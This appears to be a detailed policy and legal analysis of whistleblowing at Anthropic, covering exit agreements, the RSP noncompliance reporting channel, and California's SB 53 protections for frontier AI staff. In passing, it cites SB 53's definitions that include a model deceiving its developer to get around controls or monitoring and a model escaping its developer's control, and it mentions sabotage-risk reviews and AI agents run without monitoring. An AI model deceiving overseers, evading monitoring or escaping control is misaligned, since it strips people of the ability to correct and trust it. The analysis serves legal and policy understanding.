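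Nanda's 2024 criticisms fall on both sides of this uncertain line. His main worry was that Anthropic was too willing to push AI capabilities forward and so worsen the race between companies, which most people would accept as a safety concern. He was also somewhat sad about what he understood to be its leaders' public comments that it was too early to regulate AI, which is closer to politics. Anthropic had released him completely, so he did not have to work out which criticisms were about safety before posting. Someone who has only a safety exception does have to, and may need a lawyer's help. They could argue that such an unclear clause "could discourage" them and so breaks the RSP, but they would risk their severance payment by relying on that argument.

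The third person, quoting an internal evaluation, posts that a new model gave useful help with a biological weapon in a fifth of the company's tests and that the public Risk Report omits the result. He has the best evidence of the three but the least protection. Anthropic has limited only its non-disparagement clauses, so it can't use the non-disparagement clause against him but can still use the confidentiality clause.

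Anthropic could easily treat his figure as confidential. Its listed reasons for redacting a Risk Report include trade secrets, "other confidential business information", and details that someone could exploit to cause harm. Even the outside reviewers, whom it promises to choose partly for their candour, may not reveal confidential information.

He might do better to point out that a result is missing without revealing it. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason for it. If it marked the missing result as a redaction, he could probably argue that the redaction hides something readers need, without revealing what. If it left the result out without marking the omission, his evidence would matter most, but he would have no public redaction to point to. He would then have to publish the result anyway and risk being sued,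 or take it to a regulator and rely on the laws that limit what confidentiality clauses can forbid.

### Mutual agreements and equity

When OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, it made an exception for mutual agreements, in which each side promises not to disparage the other. The RSP clause has no such exception, so even in a mutual agreement Anthropic has to leave the employee free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the non-disparagement clause exists. The agreement can still bind the employee on other subjects. The promise in McCandlish's second reply concerned Anthropic's own obligations under these agreements. If Anthropic meets them, it has to be careful how it talks about a former employee who criticises it, which gives the critic a modest advantage.

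Equity can discourage criticism even without a non-disparagement clause. An employee who resigns to speak freely gives up unvested equity, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Employees who stay until their shares vest usually still need a private company's cooperation to sell them, and OpenAI threatened to withhold that cooperation from a former employee who refused its exit terms. McCandlish said critics had never risked losing vested equity at Anthropic, but that assurance did not cover their ability to sell it. The RSP clause would not clearly stop Anthropic from excluding a critic from a share sale either, as long as Anthropic did not make silence a condition in a contract.

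If Anthropic went public, former staff could sell their shares without asking the company, though newly listed companies commonly make insiders wait some months first. Those who kept their shares would still have a financial reason not to publish something that would lower the price.

### Releases from the old agreements

The RSP clause doesn't clearly cover the older agreements, because it limits what Anthropic will "impose" and "offer", which most naturally refers to new contracts. Enforcing a 2022 agreement against a former employee today would arguably also be imposing an obligation, but people who signed before October 2024 rely mainly on McCandlish's LessWrong comment. He told them that they could reveal their agreements and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Beth Barnes doubted that an informal email could undo a signed contract, and the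 same doubt applies to a forum comment, although Anthropic would look very bad if it broke a promise made in one.

McCandlish's first reply left the old non-disparagement promises in force on every subject except safety. Nanda asked him whether Anthropic intended to keep enforcing them, since it now thought it was wrong to ask for them routinely. Anthropic released Nanda from both his non-disparagement and secrecy promises at his request. He encouraged others to write to the company's human resources and legal departments, but warned that he could not guarantee them the same result.

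It is unclear how many others there are. Nanda believed he was not the person behind Habryka's allegation, which would make at least two agreements. Habryka declined to estimate a total because he thought doing so would reveal too much confidential information. McCandlish invited people with concerns about an old agreement to email human resources but did not mention any plan to contact everyone who had signed. Unless Anthropic has since written to them privately, someone who took a severance payment in 2022 and does not read LessWrong may still believe they are forbidden to mention it.

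## How Anthropic's internal reporting channel works

An employee who publishes a test result that Anthropic left out of a Risk Report may be sued for breach of confidentiality. Reporting the omission to Anthropic carries much less legal risk, because the company is already entitled to the information. The *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* contains the detailed procedure for Anthropic's internal reporting channel, and a clause in the RSP sets minimum standards for it. The drawback is that everyone who must hear about the report works for the company or sits on its board.

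### From a 2023 promise to a published policy

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first RSP to create a policy for reporting noncompliance. In May 2024, it announced that it had recently created the policy and that employees could report concerns about the RSP anonymously to the RSO, but it did not publish the text. Someone responded by asking where an employee should go if a danger seemed serious enough to tell a government, and suggested that Anthropic put the answer in the policy. Anthropic has since done this only in part.

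The fullest description of the early channel comes from an Anthropic employee who tried it in 2024 but stopped at the text box to avoid filing a nuisance report. The employee had forgotten the address and searched the company's internal short links to find it. The link led to a two-page policy, which linked to a reporting site run by an outside company. Anyone could open the site from a personal computer, even after leaving Anthropic. People making a report could attach documents, and they got a random password to log in later, add information and exchange messages without giving a name.

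The same employee said they would normally just post a concern on Slack, the company's chat system, and was very confident that colleagues would welcome even a serious one. Many people at Anthropic may feel the same. But someone who trusts their colleagues that much has little need for an anonymous channel, so the account is better evidence of how the site worked than of whether a frightened employee would use it.

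An employee who did not trust McCandlish, then the RSO, with a report could send it to the board instead, where Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, was responsible for it. Critics quickly pointed out that a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would therefore go to his sister. The employee who had tried the site thought Daniela would handle such a complaint properly, but agreed that contacting her might be uncomfortable and offered to suggest adding another director.

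Version 2.0 of the RSP, published in October 2024, put the main features of the channel in writing. Anthropic committed to let staff notify the RSO anonymously, protect them from retaliation, provide a way to escalate reports about the RSO to at least one board member, and investigate reports. The detailed policy stayed internal for another 14 months.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI had been campaigning since July for AI companies to publish theirs, with the support of more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic was the second major AI company to do so, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The second claim is slightly generous, because less than three months earlier California had passed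 SB 53, which requires large AI developers to have an internal channel. But publication was Anthropic's own choice, and Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had not published their policies in full.

Anthropic soon revised the policy, releasing a new version internally in February 2026 and publicly on 24 March, according to its log of RSP updates. The new version added reporting channels, gave employees a way to ask informally about possible violations, and brought the policy into line with version 3.0 of the RSP. The public version was therefore out of date for at least three weeks. The RSP commits Anthropic to publishing changes to the RSP itself by the day they take effect, but it makes no such commitment about the reporting policy.

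### What changed in February 2026

The RSP sets minimum standards for the channel, so a fair comparison has to include the version of the RSP in force under each policy. The December policy operated under version 2.2, and the February policy operates under version 3. Anthropic lists no change to the noncompliance clause in its changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4.

| | December 2025 policy and RSP 2.2 | February 2026 policy and RSP 3 |
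|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The RSO, or the president if the report is about the RSO | The RSO or another leader. Staff must have the option of at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. A board member must be among the recipients of a report about the RSO |
| Duty to investigate | Anthropic investigates possible noncompliance that staff report or that it identifies in other ways | Anthropic promptly investigates formal reports. An informal conversation does not trigger an investigation |
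| Board reporting | The RSO regularly tells the board about substantial cases and overall trends | The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any that is substantiated and involves a material safety risk |
| Anonymity | Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside provider | Staff can report by email or through an anonymous hotline |

The new rule on board reporting is the biggest improvement. Under version 2.2, the RSO had to tell the board only about "substantial cases" and trends, so an RSO who wrongly dismissed a report could also decide it was not substantial and leave it out. Now the quarterly update must cover reports of potential noncompliance "whether substantiated or not", so directors can ask why the same complaint has been rejected repeatedly.

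Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to investigate noncompliance that it had "otherwise identified", for example through an auditor or a worried manager. Version 3 requires an investigation only when the company receives a report. Anthropic would probably still look into a serious breach that came to light in another way, but it no longer promises to. The clause doesn't cover a breach that everyone on a team knows about but nobody reports.

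### One report from start to finish

Suppose the latest Risk Report describes automated monitoring of the AI agents inside Anthropic. An engineer discovers that one team ran its agents without the monitoring for five weeks, and that the draft of the next report does not mention the lapse.

The lapse alone may not break the policy. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practice in line with the description or to track noteworthy deviations and report them, usually in the next Risk Report. Anthropic would breach the policy if it left out a noteworthy lapse. Whether five unmonitored weeks were noteworthy is a matter of judgment, and the engineer may be wrong about it, or may not know that a colleague is already adding the lapse to the report.

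She could therefore begin with an informal question. This option is a sensible addition to the policy because it lets people check a suspicion without accusing anyone, and a quick answer might settle the matter. But she might get a reassuring answer that nobody examines. She has to make a formal report to get an investigation, because an informal conversation doesn't oblige Anthropic to conduct one. The directors would probably never hear of the conversation either, since the quarterly board updates concern reports.

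She can send a report by email or through the anonymous hotline. A case manager handles it, and it goes to the RSO or another leader. Anthropic must then "promptly investigate", though the RSP sets no deadline. It must document the report and its findings whatever it concludes. If it finds she was right, it must also take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", which in this case might mean only adding the lapse to the next Risk Report and making sure the monitoring is on.

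The RSP does not require Anthropic to hold back a Risk Report, or a model, while it investigates. If the engineer reported the problem a week before publication, Anthropic could publish the misleading version before the investigation ended. The directors might not know that anyone had objected, because if her objection arrived just after a quarterly update, they might not hear of it until the next one, almost three months later.

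The board hears about a report before the quarterly update only if Anthropic determines that the report is substantiated and "involves a material safety risk". Anthropic makes both judgments itself, and it can't make the first until the investigation is far enough along. The second condition could exclude many real breaches. For example, if the unmonitored agents turned out to have done nothing wrong, Anthropic might reasonably decide that the risk had not been material, and the board would learn of the omission only in the quarterly update.

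The noncompliance clause mentions only the board, and Anthropic does not promise to tell the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees might well find out anyway, because they receive regular briefings on matters related to Risk Reports.

If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company *will* notify the board and *may* notify the public. Announcing a security failure before repairing it would help attackers, and some breaches involve information about individuals or partners. Those are good reasons to delay a notice or leave out details, but Anthropic could still have promised a short public summary once it had fixed the problem.

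In the engineer's case, the public should still find out, because the correct response to a missing disclosure is to publish it, perhaps with redactions. Correcting other breaches would not necessarily inform the public. For example, if Anthropic failed to commission an outside review it should have commissioned, it could substantiate the report, tell the directors and discipline someone, all without telling the public about the noncompliance. It would still have fully followed its reporting procedure.

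### An officer with two jobs

The RSO handles reports of noncompliance but also approves the decisions and documents those reports may be about. In the example, the engineer would by default be telling the RSO that a document awaiting the RSO's approval is misleading. Even a scrupulous person would find it hard to judge that report impartially.

The arrangement has a practical advantage because the RSO knows the policy better than anyone, has authority over its implementation, and can often correct a mistake the same day. The RSO may be the best person to tell about an honest oversight, which is presumably the most common kind of breach, but is close to the worst person to tell about a breach that the RSO had approved or would prefer to hide.

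To address conflicts of interest, Anthropic requires that staff have more than one recipient to choose from, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. This prevents the simplest conflict, in which the alternative recipient is the RSO's subordinate. The executive may still not be very independent of the RSO, because senior executives work closely together and the RSO has so far been one of the most senior people at the company. Both McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, whom AIWI identified as the RSO in December 2025, are co-founders. An executive who received a report would also need to know what the RSP required, and the RSO has the authority to interpret it.

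Under the RSP, when a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, "at least one recipient will be a member of the Board". It isn't clear how broadly this rule applies. The RSO is responsible for implementing the policy, so almost any serious breach could count as the RSO's conduct, but Anthropic could also limit the rule to personal misconduct, such as falsifying a result. A reporter who wants a director involved would do well to state plainly what the RSO did or failed to do.

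The detailed policy may already meet this promise. In December it directed reports about the RSO to the president, Daniela Amodei, who was also on the board. But Anthropic could also literally keep the promise by sending the complaint to Dario Amodei, a director and the chief executive, who approves every Risk Report jointly with the RSO. The clause does not require the director to come from outside management or bar the RSO from seeing the report.

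Outsiders can't easily judge whether the February text does any better, because Anthropic redacted the leaders' names before publishing it. Employees presumably see the names, and the company may have redacted them to spare its executives unsolicited mail. But whether the recipients are independent is one of the first things an outside assessor would check, and a former employee deciding whether to use the channel would also want to know. Anthropic could settle the matter by naming a director who holds no job at the company.

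The RSP has one further protection against an RSO who ignores a report. The duty to investigate is part of the RSP, so ignoring a report is itself noncompliance, which an employee could report. This second report would clearly concern the RSO's conduct and would have to go to a board member. The protection works only if the first reporter can tell that nothing happened. The RSP includes no commitment to tell reporters the outcome, although the site that the employee tried in 2024 could at least relay messages to an anonymous reporter.

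### Evidence and anonymity

Anthropic asks staff to leave sensitive technical detail out of their reports. This is a reasonable precaution because an outside company runs the anonymous site, and a database of complaints about the most dangerous models would attract hackers. The engineer in the example can easily comply by naming the team and the dates and leaving the investigator to check the logs.

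Leaving sensitive details out of a report is harder when those details are the evidence. Suppose a researcher believes that a biology evaluation understated what a model could do because the testers used weak prompts. Her proof is a better prompt and the answer it produced, which she should not paste into a form. If she writes only that the evaluation was badly done, the complaint sounds like an ordinary scientific disagreement. The investigator would then have to ask her for more through a secure route, which may reveal who she is, or ask the evaluation team, which would learn that someone had complained.

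The team might still guess who made the report. If four people saw the results and one of them argued about the prompts in a meeting, withholding her name would protect her very little. The employee who described the channel in 2024 acknowledged this problem and saw little that Anthropic could do about it beyond a strong commitment not to retaliate. The problem is worst for the most valuable reports, because fewer people are able to notice a breach in a closely guarded project.

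Wide internal access to the unredacted Risk Report helps a little to keep reporters anonymous. At least 200 employees must receive it, so a complaint that compares it with the public version could have come from any of them. But a complaint that the unredacted version is false would usually have to come from one of the few people who know what happened.

The RSP promises to "protect reporters from retaliation". AIWI noted that the December policy went further and described raising RSP concerns internally as legally protected activity, but could not tell which law Anthropic had in mind. Naming the law would help employees, because they could enforce a statutory protection even if Anthropic changed its mind, whereas protection under company policy alone would depend on whether a court treated the policy as a binding promise.

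AIWI also cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figure that 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally, but this does not show that internal channels are unusually dangerous. AIWI also says that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had started internally, so they would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally made no difference to the risk. Employers also can't easily retaliate against someone for a report they don't know about. The figure is more a reason to keep careful records and perhaps see a lawyer before reporting than a reason to avoid the channel.

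### Concerns that do not fit the channel

Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments lists three main ways for employees to raise concerns about AI safety. An emergency system handles incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to cause harm. A general forum takes suggestions for improving safety. The noncompliance channel is specifically for violations of the RSP's safety commitments, and it is the only one of the three that the company describes as anonymous.

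Employees who think a lawful, compliant release is dangerous can therefore object in the forum, presumably under their own names. If they think Anthropic has broken a law, they have to use the company's other policies. AIWI, whose staff study such policies professionally, found the relationship between the policies "a bit confusing".

The boundary has become harder to see since Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. The framework, which responds to SB 53 and other regulations, overlaps heavily with the RSP. Both cover biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage their developers, but the framework also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the RSP sets no capability thresholds. An employee who reported that Anthropic had skipped a cyberattack assessment the framework called for might be reporting a breach of the framework, and possibly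 of the law, but not of the RSP. A helpful case manager would presumably redirect the report, but it would be safer for the policy to say that a report sent to the wrong channel in good faith gets the same treatment and protection.

It is also unclear who counts as staff. The RSP clause refers to "Anthropic staff", and the December policy was written for employees and board members. AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators could probably use the channel too, but wanted to clarify which of them, and which members of the extended workforce, Anthropic had included. Evaluators are especially well placed to notice if a Risk Report misdescribes their own tests.

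Anthropic affirms in the policy that staff may report violations of law externally, but gives no similar assurance about lawful breaches of the RSP. This partly answers the question someone asked in 2024 about telling a government. If an employee's internal report about a broken voluntary commitment goes nowhere and she takes it outside the company, she has only whatever protection the law gives her. The signatories of the right-to-warn letter wanted an anonymous process that would reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Anthropic's outside provider carries messages but has no role in judging them.

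Anthropic could extend the assurance without disclosing its trade secrets. For instance, it might let an employee take an unresolved complaint to the outside organisation that reviews its Risk Reports, which already has to keep confidential information secret. It might also let the employee go to the trustees, who are not outsiders.

### How it compares with OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements and a complaint that its contracts seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written shortly before Anthropic published its own policy, criticised OpenAI's policy as quite general, with little detail about protections for employees. It also objected that reports go through OpenAI's legal team,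 which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute.

Anthropic's channel has a similar conflict of interest. A company lawyer has a duty to protect the company, whereas the RSO may have to defend his or her own decision. An employee with a complaint about a safety evaluation might still prefer the RSO, who will at least understand it. Anthropic is also more specific about what follows a report, including a duty to investigate and quarterly updates to the board. However, its published policy covers only the RSP, which is why AIWI called it "partial."

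AIWI's assessment was a first reaction that focused mostly on openness, and it was complimentary on that point. AIWI said Anthropic was the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own whistleblowing system, with both internal and external reviews. Anthropic had not explained what it would measure or how. AIWI reserved judgment on the quality of both companies' policies, which it planned to evaluate with a framework from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation.

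AIWI points out that policies are statements of intent. It wants companies also to publish how often people use their channels, how many stay anonymous, how many suffer retaliation, and whether they were satisfied with the process. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer that he would look in Anthropic's policy for a commitment to publish such statistics. OpenAI had not made one. According to AIWI, Anthropic would be the first AI company to be this open if it published reports on use and outcomes.

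### How often staff have used it

The only public information about use of the channel comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had asked METR to review its pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report and that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations.

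The channel was then about a year and a half old. A count of zero on this subject is mildly reassuring, since many employees must have known something about how Anthropic tested and monitored these models. But the answer covered less than the question did. It left out reports about other subjects, such as biological weapons or security. It also would not include complaints that a document was misleading if they didn't allege a breach of the RSP, or concerns that were only posted on Slack. The answer was also Anthropic's own statement, and METR did not describe any check on it.

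Even if a complete count showed zero reports, it would be hard to interpret. There might be none because Anthropic followed the RSP carefully and resolved doubts in conversation, or because employees did not trust the channel or did not know that it existed. James Ball, the journalist who wrote the Transformer article, has worked with many whistleblowers and finds that they usually try an official channel only after raising a concern informally, often more than once, and concluding that the answers were inadequate. The number of informal questions would therefore be worth knowing too, although many questions and no formal reports could mean either that the answers were good or that people had given up.

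Anthropic already has most of the numbers, since it must document every formal report and update the board each quarter. Publishing the annual total and the number substantiated would be unlikely to identify anyone as long as Anthropic left out the subjects of the reports. If Anthropic doesn't publish these figures, the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports could ask a broader version of METR's question and publish the answer. Anthropic's list of topics those reviewers must address includes the quality of its reasoning and the fairness of its redactions, but not staff complaints.

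## California's whistleblower law for frontier AI staff

California protected some reports by AI company staff long before it had an AI safety law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to every industry, forbids employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal, state or local law. Employees can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

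In 2024, section 1102.5 would have protected an Anthropic employee who reported fraud, but probably not one who reported an undisclosed breach of the RSP, because breaking a voluntary policy is not in itself illegal. The section did not protect contractors. In April 2025 LawAI, a research institute for AI and the law, wrote that a new whistleblower law for AI staff would probably be redundant unless it went beyond existing law, for example by protecting people who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

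California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It gave AI developers new legal duties, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code automatically protects employees who report a breach of them. SB 53 also added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Code, which protect certain employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken the law.

### Who counts as a covered employee

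AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. But Anthropic calls itself a frontier developer and has published a framework to comply with SB 53, so it would have trouble arguing in court that the law does not apply to it.

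The protection for reporting dangers extends only to a *covered employee*, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code provisions define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, causing injury, death or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
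- a developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities is almost certainly covered, but it's unclear who else is. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

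Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. An employee who receives a written notice has good evidence that the company considers them covered, unless the company sends the notice to everybody.

The Labor Code applies only to people whose employment contracts are under California law, which may exclude some of Anthropic's staff abroad. SB 53 also does not mention former employees.

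### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

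- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

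These categories leave gaps. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital network, the attack is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however many patients might die, because a human is directing the model. A model that harmed hundreds of people separately over several months might not qualify either, since there would be no single incident. LawAI contrasts the 50-person threshold with New York's whistleblower law, under which significant harm to even one person can be enough.

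The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" for much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence, but includes them whatever their cause. An employee might fear that automated AI research would upset the global balance of power. That concern is central to the RSP, but under SB 53 the employee would still have to connect it to a weapon, an unsupervised crime or a loss of control.

An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, therefore overstated the burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a danger would do. But few people can estimate whether a newly discovered flaw threatens 40 people or 400, and someone who is unsure may decide not to risk their job.

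The newspaper also reported that, outside the catastrophic scenario, the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, and its comparison table lists reports made before harm as unprotected. The newspaper seems to confuse who is covered with what they can report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the law uses that term to define which jobs make someone a covered employee. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger before anyone has been hurt, and a breach of the act whether or not it hurt anyone.

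### Protected reports and who may receive them

Section 1107.1 protects covered employees who make two kinds of report. A *danger report* discloses that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A *violation report* discloses that the developer has broken the transparency rules in SB 53. SB 53 confirms that employees who are not covered can still make violation reports under section 1102.5.

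A covered employee can make either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They do not have to report to the company first. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

The list of recipients omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which handles incident reports from AI companies, although employees can report violations there under section 1102.5. The term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list also omits Anthropic's outside reviewers and, unless they count as having authority over the employee, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It clearly excludes journalists and the public.

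Developers may not make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. So if an evaluator knows that Anthropic left an alarming test result out of a public document, and reasonably believes that the result reveals a danger or a violation, she can show it to the attorney general despite her confidentiality clause. A former evaluator's position is less certain, though he could argue that the clause was already unlawful when he signed it as an employee.

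The attorney general can sue for a penalty when a developer has broken the act. When an employee reports a danger that breaks no law, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene, no power for the Office of Emergency Services to make the company change course, and no federal body with established jurisdiction. The danger might therefore remain even though the employee would keep her job.

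### What happens if the company retaliates

Suppose an evaluator reports a danger to the attorney general, and a month later her manager takes her off model testing. If she sues, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have moved her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This favours her considerably, because a plausible story about a reorganization would not be enough.

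She can also ask a court for a temporary order, such as one restoring her old work while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. If the judge grants the order, an appeal does not suspend it. If she wins the case, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

According to LawAI, California's Labor Commissioner can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation, which is little for a company with revenue above $500 million. Damages, legal costs and bad publicity are more likely to deter retaliation. The law also doesn't protect whistleblowers' relatives, even though both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco Bay Area.

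The Public Press noted that SB 53 does not mention the threat to vested equity that William Saunders described at OpenAI. However, the law's ban on retaliation does not list particular punishments, so cancelling a covered employee's equity because of a protected report would presumably violate it. SB 53 would not protect an employee who lost equity for criticising the company on social media.

### The anonymous channel and the attorney general's count

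Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for covered employees to report dangers and violations anonymously. This requirement is stronger than the RSP's promise of a reporting channel in two respects.

SB 53 requires the company to update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. The RSP contains no such commitment. Because updates are due monthly, a reporter who hears nothing, or keeps hearing that the matter is under review, has a good reason to go to the attorney general.

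The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses one of them, the company does not have to share it with that person, but the law, read literally, does not forbid it from doing so.

The act does not define a "reasonable" process. A company could presumably have its own lawyers run the process, despite their conflict of interest. The company could also let only covered employees use it, which would make an anonymous reporter easier to identify. The act does not expressly forbid companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

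Employees can use the internal process if they believe in *good faith* that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with *reasonable cause* to believe it. An employee who sincerely made a mistaken report through that process could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company punished them.

In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counts the internal channel and the notice of rights among the law's real advances. They matter most to people who would not otherwise have known they could go to the attorney general.

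From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the reports the office has reviewed from covered employees. It will not cover reports made only inside companies, and apparently will not cover reports by non-covered employees under section 1102.5. Employees' individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets and security.

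### When breaking the RSP also breaks the law

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, though only the attorney general can sue for it. A safety promise therefore becomes a legal duty once a company puts it in its framework, and an employee who reports that the company has broken it is reporting a violation of the law.

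Anthropic relies on its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025, although it could have made the RSP its framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. When it announced the framework, Anthropic said the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Breaking an RSP promise therefore clearly breaches SB 53 only if the compliance framework contains the same promise or SB 53 itself requires the same thing.

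The announcement describes much of the framework as an evolution of existing practices. It lists the framework's subjects, including how Anthropic evaluates models in tiers, protects their weights and responds to safety incidents, but does not identify which RSP commitments carry over. The subjects that SB 53 requires frameworks to address give some idea of where the framework and the RSP are likely to overlap.

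| RSP promise | What SB 53 requires on the subject | When breaking the promise would also be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months, and publish a transparency report with each new model | If the compliance framework sets the same deadline |
| Be candid in Risk Reports | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | If a statement is materially misleading and was not both reasonable and in good faith |
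| Maintain ASL-3 protections | Describe in the framework how the company reduces risks and secures unreleased weights, and do what it describes | If the framework commits Anthropic to the same protection |
| Get an outside review of certain redacted Risk Reports | Describe in the framework how the company uses third parties to assess risk | If the framework promises the same review |
| Publish changes to the RSP by the day they take effect | Publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, with a justification | Not if only the RSP changed |
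| Let staff report noncompliance anonymously | Give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers and breaches of the act | If covered employees are left without the process that SB 53 requires |

The ban on misleading statements is the most useful of these for exposing an undisclosed breach, because it also covers statements outside the compliance framework. A Risk Report is a statement about catastrophic risk and how Anthropic manages it, so a seriously misleading one could break the law even though no law requires Anthropic to publish one.

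The engineer in the last section's example found that a team had run its AI agents without monitoring for five weeks. If Anthropic published a Risk Report claiming that the monitoring had been continuous, she could argue that the company had made a misleading statement about how it guards against losing control of its models. Anthropic could answer that the lapse was immaterial, or that the people who approved the report reasonably believed the claim.

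She has less protection before publication, when a warning would do the most good. SB 53 protects a report that the developer "has violated" the rules, and a misleading draft is not yet a violation. To be protected, she would need to point to something that had already happened, such as a breach of a monitoring commitment in the compliance framework. Otherwise, she would have to be a covered employee and reasonably believe that the unmonitored agents posed a catastrophic danger.

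The commitments about automated AI research are perhaps the least likely to have legal force. The announcement does not list automated research among the framework's risks, yet the RSP's requirement for outside review depends on it.

An employee might also argue that the RSP is itself a frontier AI framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. SB 53 defines one as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the RSP. Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but leaves SB 53's requirements to separate documents. A court would probably accept that division. But the test under the whistleblower provisions is reasonable belief, and an employee who had read the statute could reasonably have thought that the RSP was a frontier AI framework.

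It is reasonable to keep the documents separate, because Anthropic would probably promise less if it had to put every aspiration into a legally binding document, where a mistake could bring a penalty, instead of a voluntary policy. But employees then have to compare two documents and a statute to find out whether the law protects them.

In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. A company can still weaken its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

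### An evaluator, an engineer and a contractor

Suppose a risk evaluator at Anthropic finds that a new model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the company releases it with a transparency report that omits the result. She is almost certainly a covered employee. She can report the danger, and she can also report the omission as a violation, because the transparency report must summarize the results of such assessments. She can report directly to the attorney general and disclose the confidential results.

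An employee would have much less protection if she complained that a Risk Report was a month late. A late document is not a specific danger to the public, and it breaks the law only if the compliance framework contains the same deadline. Otherwise she would have to use the internal channel and rely on Anthropic's promise not to retaliate.

A product engineer on Anthropic's coding tools might discover that the filters against biological weapons were off for a week in one product. Even if he thinks this was extremely dangerous, a report about the danger would probably not be protected, because safety incidents are not part of his job. He could still report a violation under section 1102.5 if he reasonably believed that switching off the filters breached the compliance framework. He would be wise to read the framework first and name the commitment he believes was breached, because if he describes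 only the danger, Anthropic could argue that he never reported a violation of law.

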